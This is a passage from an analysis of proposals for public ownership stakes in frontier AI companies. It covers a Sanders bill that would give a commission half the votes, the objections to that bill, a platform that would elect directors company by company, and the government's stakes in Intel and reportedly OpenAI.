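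A seven-member commission would cast the fund's votes and choose as many directors as its shares allowed. Sanders wants the public to have "the ability to stand up and say no". With exactly half the votes, the commission could block any ordinary proposal. It could often pass its own too, because some shareholders never vote. Intelsat's members waited years to end Comsat's majority, but the public would get this power almost immediately. Congressional researchers warned in a report that the bill could face constitutional challenges, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026). Earlier rulings on compensation help explain that warning.

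The main objection is that competing companies, which now have separate owners, would all share one very powerful shareholder. The bill bars the commission from voting in ways that coordinate competitors and requires it to publish its votes every quarter. But the bill also requires the commission to pursue the same goals at every company, including worker welfare and public safety. Up to four commissioners, a majority, could belong to one party. A party that held the presidency and both houses of Congress could therefore control the commission for five years, which might outlast its control of the government. Reason (2026) calls the arrangement an entirely new regulatory regime.

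Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, adds that a government with so much control would want to make sure the companies never fail. The bill bars the fund from bailing them out, though Congress could still use other money. A similar problem could arise with any later time limit. If voters received $1,000 a year from AI profits, many of them would join the lobby to extend the rights that produced those profits.

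Supporters of public stakes see a civic benefit as well as a financial one. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue that critics overlook these "civic dividends". Abdul for Senate's platform *First, Do No Harm* (2026) supports the Sanders bill but would go further on control, by having the public appoint or elect just over half of the directors at frontier companies. It would also make Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta give up controlling interests in frontier developers within a set period. Electing directors separately for each company would divide power better than a single commission would, if voters paid attention to the elections.

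President Trump has suggested that companies could give the public "pieces" of themselves. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) found no legal mechanism for this, although the government had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM. The Intel stake is about 10% of the company and comes with no board seats or votes, according to Better Than Random. OpenAI reportedly discussed giving the government 5% (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*).

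A small, non-voting stake would give the government some of the profit but leave the owner in control. It could even strengthen the owner's position, because the government would earn more when it regulated less. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI may want a public fund partly as insurance against regulation. Democrats will have more power to examine government investments after the November elections, but Harder (2026), in *Democrats debate taking a page from Trump's economic playbook*, reports that Trump's approach is also gaining support.

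None of these proposals is a time limit. The Sanders bill would take effect at once, and the commission's power would have no end date. A version designed to prevent lock-in could increase the public's votes over several years, have a separate body cast them at each company, and limit those bodies to blocking specified decisions. Their powers could expire unless Congress renewed them.
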